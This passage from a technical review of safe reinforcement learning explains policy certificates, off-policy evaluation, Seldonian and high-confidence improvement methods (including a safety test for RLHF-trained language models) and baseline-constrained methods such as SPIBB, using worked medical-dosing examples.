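and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried an action in a given state. Suppose that n is 10,000 for every combination of state and action. Then φ² is 0.00082 and the correction term is about 9.3, which is more than the maximum return. ORLC cuts its values off at the ends of the possible range, so its return certificate is the interval from 0 to 5. It has then run for at least 80,000 episodes and the user has learned nothing from the certificate. By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.014 for 10,000 trials of a single treatment with results between 0 and 1.

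After a million tries of every combination, which take at least eight million episodes, the correction term is about 0.1. However, the algorithm applies it in both directions at each of the five steps, and another part of the margin widens the certificate further. For a policy with middling returns, working backwards through the steps gives a certificate about 2.2 wide, which is still almost half of the scale.

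Most of this width comes from the constant 45, which Dann and colleagues chose to keep the formula simple. They call the margins "slightly loose", which understates the looseness for a problem of this size. Their appendix contains a tighter version with the same theoretical guarantees. It computes several valid margins and uses the smallest, with separate margins for the upper and lower values. Even with only the simplest of these margins, the certificate in the example is at most 2.4 wide after 10,000 tries and at most 0.24 after a million. The appendix version is therefore a better starting point for anyone who wants to use ORLC.

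The researchers used the tighter version when they compared learning speed. On random problems with 20 states and 4 actions, ORLC reached the best policy much faster than the two algorithms with the best earlier regret and PAC bounds. Its lead was larger with 50-step episodes than with 10-step ones. They attribute this to its smaller exploration bonuses.

### What a small certificate can miss

Certificates concern only the expected result. If a treatment scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a return certificate from 0.88 to 0.92 is narrow, but the treatment will still fail for about one patient in ten. Dann and colleagues suggest that future certificates for bad outcomes could use conditional value at risk, the average result among a chosen share of the worst cases. In this example, the average for the worst tenth of patients would be close to 0.

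A certificate also takes the reward function as given. The givinostat policy that ends in severe toxicity earns 60 points more than the gentler one. A valid optimality certificate for the gentler policy would therefore have to be at least 60, and the toxic policy could have a smaller one.

The failure probability δ covers only bad luck in the data, not mistakes in the model. Suppose 10,000 patients in a given state have received a dose and 75 percent of them did well. Then the manufacturer changes the formulation, and the true success rate falls to 50 percent. After another 100 patients, the estimate is still 74.8 percent, and its interval is slightly narrower than before. The certificate is now false, but nothing in the algorithm's output indicates this. The call-centre experiment did not test such a change, because the contexts changed but their relationship with the rewards stayed the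 same.

Assuming linearity carries a similar risk. Steier warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary features from a neural network can give users misleading confidence. If the true relationship has a different shape, more data tighten the algorithm's confidence bounds around the wrong answer. Steier suggests fitting linear value estimates to data from a random policy and checking whether their errors on new data grow with the number of steps. If the errors grow, the linear model is wrong.

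Dann and colleagues prove that ORLC-SI can keep issuing large certificates forever even when the linear assumption holds, with an example that translates easily into medicine. Patients of type A and type B arrive alternately. Treatment 1 always scores 0.75 for type A and 0.25 for type B, and treatment 2 does the reverse. The algorithm soon gives most patients the right treatment. But its optimistic value for treatment 2 in type A patients is at least about

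√( (ln n_A + ln n_B) / n_A )

where n_A and n_B count the patients of each type who have received treatment 2. While type A patients get treatment 1, n_A stays the same, but n_B grows with every type B patient. The value eventually passes 0.75, and a type A patient gets the wrong treatment, with a certificate of at least 0.5.

With n_A = 20, this happens after roughly 3,800 type B patients. Each time, n_A rises by one, and the total number of type B patients needed before it happens again grows by a factor of about 1.7. Eleven type A patients would get the wrong treatment by the time n_B reached a million. Dann and colleagues think an algorithm with a permanent limit on the number of large certificates would need an entirely different kind of confidence interval.

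### Policies that are neural networks

ORLC and ORLC-SI both need a table of states, and ORLC-SI also uses linear contexts. Neither is suited to controlling a walking robot, whose joint angles vary continuously. Engineers use neural networks for such tasks. Dann and colleagues left continuous states to future work. Later work extended guarantees that cover many episodes to broader families of models, but these guarantees usually assume Bellman completeness, which means roughly that the family can represent the result of every planning step exactly. Steier says this assumption can rarely be checked in practice, and lists as an open problem a Uniform-PAC guarantee for large neural networks under conditions that a user could verify from data.

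Methods that work with neural networks today mostly avoid the problem by fixing a policy and running it many times. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for buyers who receive a policy from a vendor, for instance to control antennas in a mobile network. The buyer can enter a situation and observe the action, but cannot inspect the program.

The test runs the policy 10,000 times in the buyer's simulator and counts failures. A run fails if the policy leaves the task unfinished or exceeds a safety budget. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for independent yes-or-no trials, converts the count into an upper limit on the true failure probability at 90 percent confidence. The policy passes if this limit is at most 5 percent.

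Four algorithms each trained one policy on each of three simulated robot tasks. Only two of the twelve policies passed. One navigation policy failed in 2.87 percent of runs and passed with an upper limit of 3.28 percent. Another failed in 4.60 percent of runs, and the test rejected it because its upper limit was 5.10 percent. The test counted both missing the goal and exceeding the safety budget as failures, which mattered for one policy that reached its goal in every run but exceeded the budget in 10.6 percent of them.

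These results hold only for the conditions in the simulator. When the researchers added random noise, scaled to 5 percent of each sensor's range, the failure rate of the navigation policy that had passed rose from 2.87 to 38.9 percent.

GS and colleagues also computed lower limits on the average reward, some of which were useless. The same navigation policy earned 21.7 on average, but its guaranteed minimum was −278. The margin is 300 because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin proportional to the range of possible rewards, which they must have set at about 20,000. The same margin mattered less for a walking robot, which had an average reward of 2,881 and a guaranteed minimum of 2,581. Limits on failure probabilities avoid this problem because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

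Certifying a good policy takes far fewer than 10,000 runs. If no failures occur, 45 runs are enough to certify a failure probability of at most 5 percent. With one failure the number rises to 77, with ten to 306 and with a hundred to 2,275. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs gradually while certification still looks possible. But the Clopper–Pearson bound, like Hoeffding's inequality, requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance, so a tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first pass needs wider intervals.

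### Predicting the return of a fixed policy

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, used only 100 runs per policy. They trained controllers for five simulated walking and running machines, stopped the learning and recorded the runs. They then trained a second neural network to predict the controller's discounted return (in which later rewards count for less) from the machine's state. Their certificate is an upper bound on the average squared error of these predictions.

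The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which works with a probability distribution over possible networks instead of a single network. The user chooses one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data and another, the posterior, afterwards. The gap between the error on the data and the guaranteed error depends on

( KL(posterior ‖ prior) + ln(2√N / δ) ) / N

where N is the number of data points and KL measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. A good prior therefore gives a tighter bound. The researchers divided the 100 runs into six batches, from 3 runs up to 50, and used the result from each batch as the prior for the next.

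The correlation between the bounds and the errors on 100 new runs exceeded 0.9 on nearly all the machines for well-trained controllers. It was weaker for early controllers. For a one-legged hopping machine, it was 0.4 with the basic method and 0.65 with six batches. On the simulated humanoid, the six-batch method gave bounds as tight as the basic method did with twice the data.

Tasdighi and colleagues consider the bounds tight enough for practical use, but the bounds limit only the error in predicting a controller's return. A controller that always falls over immediately has a low return that is easy to predict, so it could receive an excellent certificate. A user would need a separate limit on the return itself. The theory also assumes independent data points, while successive states in a run depend on each other. The researchers kept only every third or fifth state, which weakens this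 dependence but does not remove it. Steier makes the same criticism of PAC-Bayes work in reinforcement learning generally, though he values the PAC-Bayes approach for not requiring the true relationship to belong to an assumed family.

### Extending a test to a new policy

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) derives a safety limit for a policy that nobody has run yet, starting from a baseline policy that is already fairly safe. In the paper's simulation, a small vehicle has to reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the baseline gave an upper limit of 0.9 percent on the probability that the baseline would violate this requirement.

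The new policy may then give each action at most α times the probability that the baseline gives it. If α is 1.12 and the baseline takes an action 10 percent of the time in some state, the new policy may take it at most 11.2 percent of the time. It can never take an action that the baseline never takes. Any particular run of T steps is therefore at most α^T times as likely as before. Adding up all the runs that break the rule gives

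ε_new ≤ ε_base · α^T

This needs no model of the environment, but the environment and the starting conditions have to stay the same.

The limit grows very quickly as α increases. With 21 steps, an α of 1.12 raises it from 0.9 percent to about 10 percent, and an α of 1.25 raises it to nearly 100 percent. The policy allowed under the 10 percent limit reaches the goal only 2.1 percent faster. The researchers had already made the vehicle choose actions a tenth as often and reduced the maximum from 100 steps to 21. With 100 steps, an α of 1.12 would multiply the limit by more than 80,000.

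The policies were in fact much safer than this. For α between 1 and 1.25, limits computed from 1,000 test runs stayed at around 2.5 percent. When the researchers trained the new policy under the restriction, the tested limit was still 2.5 percent at α = 100, and the vehicle reached the goal about 14 percent sooner. But the researchers could know this only after running the new policy. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is very conservative and suits only short tasks.

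| | What the certificate limits | Runs needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Dann and colleagues | Expected return and optimality gap | None of the new policy, but data from all earlier episodes |
| GS and colleagues | Probability of failure, and average reward | 10,000 of the policy itself in each condition (at least 45 for a 5 percent limit) |
| Tasdighi and colleagues | Error in predicting the return | 100 of the policy itself |
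| Cloete and colleagues | Probability of breaking a safety rule | About 10,000 of the baseline, none of the new policy |

All these experiments ran in simulators, so the certificates for neural networks are only as reliable as the simulator. Without a simulator, a hospital using the test for sealed programs would have to treat at least 45 patients with an uncertified policy, with no failures, before it could certify a 5 percent limit. It would have to start again whenever the policy changed.

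## Can a new policy be judged from old data?

A hospital without a simulator can use its records to evaluate a new policy. If doctors have treated 10,000 patients under an existing protocol, some of those patients happened to receive the doses that the new policy would have given them. Off-policy evaluation uses these cases to estimate the new policy's return before it treats anyone. The records usually come from the baseline policy, the trusted one already in use.

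### Reweighting the records

The standard method is importance sampling. It gives a record more weight if the new policy would have produced it more often than the baseline did, and less weight otherwise. Suppose that the baseline gives treatment A to 80 percent of patients and B to 20 percent, and the new policy would reverse these shares. A record of B then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a record of A gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If 80 patients on A averaged 0.60 and 20 patients on B averaged 0.70, the estimated return of the new policy is

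(80 × 0.25 × 0.60 + 20 × 4 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.68

In an episode with T steps, the weights of the steps multiply. A record with total reward R gives the estimate

ρ̂ = R × π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_old(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_new(a_T | s_T)/π_old(a_T | s_T)

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The final estimate is the average of ρ̂ over all records. Transition probabilities do not appear in the formula, because a patient's response to a dose does not depend on which policy chose it. The hospital therefore needs no model of the disease. The estimate is also unbiased, which means that its average over many hypothetical sets of records would equal the true return.

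### Why long episodes defeat it

Suppose the baseline chooses evenly between two actions at each of 20 steps, while the new policy always takes the same action in a given state. Only about one record in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) matches the new policy at every step. A matching record has a weight of about a million, and all others have a weight of zero. With 100,000 records, there is a 91 percent chance that none matches, which makes the estimate zero. If one record matches and has a return of 0.5, the estimate is 5.2, even though the maximum return is 1. The estimate is still unbiased because the rare huge values balance the frequent zeros, but it varies too much for a hospital to use.

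A new policy that stays closer to the baseline is much easier to evaluate. As a rough rule, dividing the number of records by the average squared weight gives how many records from the new policy itself would be equally informative. The table applies this rule to 10,000 records of 20 steps each, again with a baseline that chooses evenly between two actions.

| How often the new policy takes its preferred action | Average squared weight | What 10,000 records are worth |
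|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 2.2 | about 4,600 records |
| 80 percent | 470 | about 21 records |
| 100 percent | 1,048,576 | less than one record |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) attributes the problem to variances that multiply from step to step. It proposes weights based on the ratio of how often each policy visits a given state. This avoids the long product, but the ratios are difficult to estimate. Another variant weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that both variants can have higher variance than plain importance sampling in episodes of limited length, and gives conditions under which they reduce it.

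To decide whether a policy is good enough, a hospital needs a lower limit on the policy's return as well as an estimate. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that the usual formulas can give limits that are far too low. Its example is a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 100,000 records of up to 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Because that range is so wide, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower limit of −5,831,000, even though the return cannot be negative.

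The researchers' solution was to cap the weighted returns, replacing every value above a number c by c. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower limit for the capped values is also valid for the true return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return is at least

Ȳ − s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n capped values. The algorithm picks the cap using a twentieth of the records and computes the limit from the rest. With a cap of 100, the last term subtracts only about 0.009, and the lower limit in the car problem came to 0.154. This is a useful limit, but it took 100,000 records.

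### Adding a model

A model-based method estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the records, then simulates the new policy. It can also use records that match the new policy for only part of an episode, so its estimates vary much less than those from importance sampling. But they are biased if the model has the wrong form, and more data do not remove that bias. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses models because importance sampling can require impractical amounts of data in robotics.

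Doubly robust estimators combine both approaches. They start with a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct it. For a patient who received the treatment in question, which the baseline gives with probability p, the estimate is

prediction + (outcome − prediction) / p

For patients who did not receive the treatment, the estimate is the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts 0.70 for a treatment whose true average is 0.60, and the probability p of receiving it is 0.2. The one patient in five who received the treatment contributes 0.70 − 0.10/0.2 = 0.20 on average, and the other four contribute 0.70 each. The overall average is 0.60, so the correction has removed the model's error.

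Often p is also unknown, because nobody recorded how likely the doctor was to choose each treatment. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Policy Learning with Abstention* that the remaining error then depends on the product of the errors in p and in the prediction. If both are off by about 0.1, the estimate is off by something like 0.01, but if both are badly wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too.

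### Testing a candidate on data it has not seen

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses the lower limit to decide when to replace a policy. The user chooses a minimum return ρ₋, such as the estimated return of the baseline, and a failure probability δ. The probability that the algorithm outputs a policy whose true return is below ρ₋ must be at most δ.

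The algorithm first uses a fifth of the records to choose a candidate, the policy with the highest estimated return among those it predicts will pass the later test. For these estimates it uses a variant of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes them slightly biased but much steadier. It then uses the other four fifths of the records to compute a lower limit on the candidate's return. If the limit is at least ρ₋, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its baseline.

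The split is necessary because a policy tends to look too good on the data used to choose it. ORLC handles this problem with wider margins instead. If an algorithm tested 20 bad policies on the same records with a δ of 0.05, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 percent. With the split, only one candidate reaches the test, so the chance of passing a bad policy stays within δ.

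Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the lower limit. The capped formula makes no false assumptions, but the limit it gives is very cautious. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data to see how much the average varies. The researchers call the algorithm "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap, because either can exceed the permitted error rate.

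They checked all three on a skewed distribution, allowing an error rate of 5 percent. The capped formula made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate approached 5 percent from below as the samples grew, and the bootstrap's stayed near 5 percent throughout. But this distribution was much less extreme than the weighted returns in the car problem. The largest of 100,000 draws from it would typically be about seven times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) also objects that the normality assumption is false when there are few records.

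In the car problem, the algorithm with the capped formula never changed the policy when it had 50 records. It could improve the policy safely with 900 records, or with 400 when it also limited how far the candidate could differ from the baseline. With 5,000 records, all three versions found an optimal policy.

The researchers also ran the algorithm in repeated rounds, in which each approved policy collected data for the next. They used the car problem, a small grid maze and a simulator of online advertising that they had fitted to data from a Fortune 20 company. The bootstrap version guaranteed improvements with as few as 50 records. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases in the car problem and never in the other two. These runs reused test records from earlier rounds, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”,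 ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) later corrected the permitted error over k rounds to kδ, which applies even with fresh records.

δ limits the chance that a test approves a bad policy, not the share of approved policies that are bad. Suppose that 100 hospitals each test a candidate slightly worse than their baseline, with a δ of 0.05. About five candidates might pass, and all five would be bad. The guarantee would still hold, because the other 95 hospitals would have kept their baselines. How far a hospital can trust an approved policy therefore depends partly on how good its candidates usually are.

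### "No Solution Found"

High Confidence Policy Improvement protects only against a low return. As the givinostat rewards showed, a policy with a higher return can still be more toxic. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the approach to any harm that the user can measure. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, as UMass Amherst explained in its announcement. If D is the data and a(D) is the policy or other solution that the algorithm returns, a Seldonian algorithm satisfies

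P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a positive value means too much of it. For example, g could be the rate of severe toxicity under the new policy minus the rate under the baseline. A user can set several such limits, each with its own δ, without deciding how many points of reward a case of toxicity is worth. The user also does not need to know g for any policy, because the algorithm estimates it from the data.

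Most Seldonian algorithms choose a candidate on one part of the data and test it on the other. They return "No Solution Found" unless the test gives enough confidence that the candidate respects every limit. This answer always counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned anything else would satisfy the definition. As with policy certificates, satisfying the definition is not enough to make an algorithm useful, and it must also find a solution reasonably often.

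The researchers tested the idea on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The policy calculated how much insulin to inject before a meal, and each record covered one day. A new policy was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial policy. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that broke this limit, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward function included a penalty for it. It chose the policy with the best estimate, however uncertain that estimate was. The short records probably helped the Seldonian algorithm, since a day contains only a few meals.

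The method also works outside reinforcement learning, for example in predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian version kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 percent probability.

The word "approximately" is needed because some of these algorithms use the t-test. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, as their insulin algorithm does. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained.

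### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Those predictions serve as the reward. HC-RLHF learns a reward for helpfulness and a score for harmfulness from separate comparisons.

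Evaluating a language model this way is much easier than evaluating a treatment policy. The model can answer test prompts in a laboratory without harming anyone, so the researchers can score its own answers and need no importance weights. Each episode is also a single step, from prompt to answer. The candidate passes if

mean cost + t · s / √m ≤ τ

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, t is a factor from Student's t-test and τ is the highest average cost the user allows. With 4,000 prompts and a δ of 0.1, the margin is just 2 percent of the standard deviation. During training, HC-RLHF uses a wider margin so that the candidate is more likely to pass the test.

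The researchers trained three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a similar constraint but no test. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, each using 1,000 training examples, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Even if the trials were independent, 30 successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 percent, just under the permitted 10 percent. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would have rejected a model that broke the limit.

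In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 examples, reserved 4,000 for the test and tightened the limit from 0 to −12. With only one run per setting, Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but failed at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

The safer models were at least as helpful. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts from two versions of Llama, one trained with HC-RLHF and the other with Safe RLHF. It rated the HC-RLHF answers more helpful in 55 percent of cases and less helpful in 30 percent. It rated them less harmful in 46 percent of cases and more harmful in 29 percent.

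The guarantee applies to the average of a learned score, which can differ greatly from actual harm. The comparisons determine only the differences between costs, since adding 10 to every cost would fit them equally well. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these out, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Rare disasters are also hard to detect. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test with 4,000 prompts will produce no catastrophic answers about two times in three, and the t-test's limit may then be far too low.

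### Asking less of the data

A hospital with few records can make better use of them by changing fewer decisions. Sawarni and colleagues designed a method that does this for problems with a single choice between two treatments. It first finds a set of policies that all look nearly optimal. Where these policies disagree about a patient, the method can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline. It learns to do this from a small bonus for abstaining, and a larger bonus makes it abstain more often.

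Like High Confidence Policy Improvement, the method tests its candidates on separate data, but it computes a lower limit on the difference between the new policy and the baseline. Patients whom both policies would treat the same way add nothing to this difference, so they add no noise to the estimate. If the policies disagree about only a tenth of patients, the variance of the estimate could be about a tenth of what it would be if they disagreed about everyone. The method tries five bonus sizes, divides δ among the five tests, and returns the first policy that passes.

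The researchers used synthetic data to compare the abstaining method with two versions of the 2015 method and a simpler method that picks the policy with the best estimate and tests it once against the baseline. With 500 patients or fewer, the simpler method did best. From 1,000 patients on, the abstaining method found improvements most often and had the largest average gain across different gaps between the baseline and the best policy. It kept its error rate at or below the permitted 5 percent.

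Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) show in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* that finding a policy better than the baseline can take far less data than finding the best policy. The best policy must choose correctly for every type of patient, including those for whom the choice makes almost no difference. Suppose a treatment changes the outcome by 0.3 for one type and by 0.01 for another. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 900 times as many patients, but a policy can beat the baseline without detecting it.

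Bastani and colleagues also ask how much data it takes to show that an improving policy exists, without identifying one. This can take even less data, although they prove it only for comparisons with a restricted class of algorithms for finding improvements. For example, results for 100 types of patient may vary more than chance could explain, even if the evidence on each type is too weak to show who benefits. A hospital with these results could not yet change its treatments, but it would know that a larger trial might be worth the cost.

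### What the old data must satisfy

All these methods need coverage, meaning that the old data must include the actions the new policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. If the baseline never gave 200 mg to patients with low platelets, no weighting of the data can show what that dose would do to them. Steier notes that reliable improvement without coverage requires further assumptions. Where coverage is poor, he recommends reporting an interval for the policy's return and waiting for more data before using the policy.

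Missing actions can make the test too cautious or too lenient, depending on what it measures. Importance sampling effectively assigns a value of zero to any episode that the baseline could never have produced. If returns lie between 0 and 1, this makes the new policy look worse than it is, so the lower limit remains valid, as Thomas and colleagues prove in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. If the test measures harm, such as the rate of severe bleeding, zero is the best possible value, so the method would underestimate the harm and a dangerous policy could pass. A hospital that wants to limit harm therefore has to check separately that the baseline could have taken every action the new policy might take.

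Rare actions are also a problem. Sawarni and colleagues assume that every patient has at least a probability κ of receiving each treatment, and their bound on the shortfall from the best policy grows with 1/κ². If the rarer of two treatments has a probability of 0.1, that factor is 25 times as large as when both have a probability of 0.5.

The records must also include every cause that affects both the choice of treatment and its outcome. Suppose that half of all patients are robust and half are frail, and that doctors can see which but the records do not show it. Robust patients do well 80 percent of the time and frail ones 40 percent, whatever the dose. Doctors give the high dose to 80 percent of robust patients and 20 percent of frail ones. In the records, 72 percent of patients on the high dose did well, compared with 48 percent on the low dose, although the dose made no difference. An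 evaluation of a policy that always gives the high dose would converge on a success rate of 72 percent, but the true rate is 60 percent.

An advertising system avoids this problem if it chooses ads at random with known probabilities and stores those probabilities along with the user data it relied on. Hospital records seldom meet this standard, because doctors act on information they do not write down.

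Finally, the world must not change between collecting the data and using the policy. Thomas and colleagues warn in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that their guarantees are only approximate if it does, and note that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users keep sending the same mix of prompts, but some may rephrase harmful requests to get around the model's training. Sawarni and colleagues give the example of a vaccine policy based on data about an older version of the vaccine. They prove that a bonus for abstaining is equivalent to preparing for the worst shift in outcomes up to a certain size, provided that abstaining means choosing between the two treatments at random. Anyone using this method still has to guess how large the shift might be, because the old data contain no information about it.

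## How can policies be replaced without getting worse?

A test on held-out records approves or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. Suppose a new givinostat policy chooses better doses in 480 of the 487 states and makes bad guesses in the other seven. If the test rejects it, the hospital loses the 480 improvements too. Safe policy improvement requires only that, with high probability, the new policy is at most a set margin worse than the baseline. Several methods try to meet this requirement by starting from the baseline and limiting how much, or in which states, the new policy can differ from it.

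### Taking a small step

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, presented conservative policy iteration, which moves only part of the way from the current policy to a candidate. At each step of an episode, the new policy follows the candidate with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise:

π_new = (1 − α) · π_old + α · π_candidate

Suppose a treatment has twelve cycles and α is 0.01. The candidate then makes exactly one decision in about 11 percent of episodes, and two or more in only 0.6 percent. Nearly all its decisions therefore concern patients whom the old policy treats both before and afterwards. Experience with the old policy is a good guide to the value of such a single departure. If α were 0.5, the candidate would make two or more decisions in 99.7 percent of episodes, and patients could end up in states that the old policy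 rarely reached.

The benefit of single departures grows in proportion to α, while the possible harm from combining them grows with α². Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, derive a bound that has this form when the old policy's values are known exactly:

gain ≥ α · γA / (1 − γ) − α² · γ²DW / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps ahead counts about half as much. A is the average advantage of the candidate's choices over the old policy's, in the situations the old policy leads to. D measures how much the two policies differ, on a scale from 0 to 2, and W is the range of the advantages across situations.

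With γ = 0.95, A = 0.02, D = 1 and W = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is about 0.38α − 18α². It peaks at 0.002 when α is about 0.01 and disappears once α exceeds 0.021. If each reward is between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 20, so a guaranteed gain of 0.002 is tiny. The learner would need many such steps to improve substantially.

TRPO and PPO, two of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, were developed from this method and also keep each new policy close to the previous one, but they lack its guarantee. Eshwar and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires accurate values for every combination of state and action, which a neural network trained on limited data cannot supply. They propose an algorithm that maintains a lower limit on the policy's values and never lets that limit fall from one update to the next. The true return may still drop after an update, but not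 below the limit. However, their method uses the transition probabilities, which a learner in a hospital would have to estimate.

### Comparing two policies in the same world

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that a rule that accepts a new policy only if its worst plausible return exceeds the baseline's best plausible return can reject a policy that is certainly better. In the paper's example, both policies pass through a state whose outcome is uncertain. The baseline earns 10 if that state turns out well and −10 if it turns out badly. The new policy does the same thing there but makes a better choice earlier, so it earns 11 or −9, one point more in either case. The rule still rejects it because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10.

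Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within each possible world and look for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement:

maximise over π: the minimum over M of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_baseline, M) ]

M ranges over all sets of transition probabilities consistent with the data. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero, so the best policy's guaranteed improvement is never negative. If the true probabilities are among these sets, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline.

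The best choice may involve randomness. Suppose there are two possible worlds. Treatment A is better than the baseline by 1 in the first world and equal to it in the second, and treatment B is the reverse. Neither treatment guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 in either world.

The researchers also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Their practical version assumes that the transition probabilities are exactly right for the actions the baseline takes and allows for errors only in the others. They tested it on a simplified model of customers using a website and on trading electricity with a battery. With little data, it improved on the baseline, while a policy that trusted the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline.

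The assumption is reasonable for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, since its records will contain many examples of that action. It is much riskier for a baseline that takes every action at least occasionally, such as a group of doctors with different habits, because the practical version would then treat every estimate as exact, even one based on two patients.

### Changing only the well-documented decisions

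*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses a simpler rule, called SPIBB. The algorithm counts how often each action was taken in each state in the records. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. It may redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions based on the records.

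Suppose that in some state the baseline gives 50 mg to 60 percent of patients, 100 mg to 30 percent and 150 mg to 10 percent. The hospital has 100 records of this state in the same proportions, and the threshold is 20 records. Only ten records are of 150 mg, so SPIBB keeps giving that dose to 10 percent of patients. It gives the other 90 percent whichever of 50 and 100 mg has the higher estimated long-run value.

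Laroche and colleagues compare SPIBB to the KWIK learner, in that SPIBB follows the baseline wherever a KWIK learner would output "I don't know". SPIBB needs only the records and the baseline's action probabilities, whereas conservative policy iteration assumes that the learner can restart the environment from a chosen range of states. SPIBB also avoids the long products of weights that make importance sampling unreliable in long episodes.

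Under this rule, SPIBB would still give 150 mg to one patient in ten even if eight of the ten patients on that dose had suffered a severe bleed. The researchers also tested a variant that can take rarely recorded actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. It did better in most of their experiments, even in the worst runs, but their proof of safety does not cover it.

One of those experiments used a grid of 25 squares, where an agent moved in the intended direction only 75 percent of the time. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of records and trained each algorithm on each one. An ordinary algorithm that treated the records as accurate improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared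 only once or twice in a set, and a lucky result could make such an action look excellent. The average return over SPIBB's worst 1 percent of runs was at least as high as the baseline's, except when both the threshold and the number of episodes were low, where it sometimes fell slightly below.

The researchers also built a version for neural networks. It counts similar states together because exact states rarely repeat. In a simulated helicopter task, an ordinary network trained on the records performed worse than the baseline. With a threshold of at least 8, the SPIBB version performed better than the baseline both on average and in the worst tenth of runs.

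### Sixteen million records

SPIBB's guarantee depends on the threshold. According to the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ) ) − estimated improvement

where V is the largest possible return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The last term is how much better the new policy looks in the estimated model. Since nobody knows this before running the algorithm, a user who wants to fix ζ in advance has to set it to zero, which gives the threshold

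N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ)

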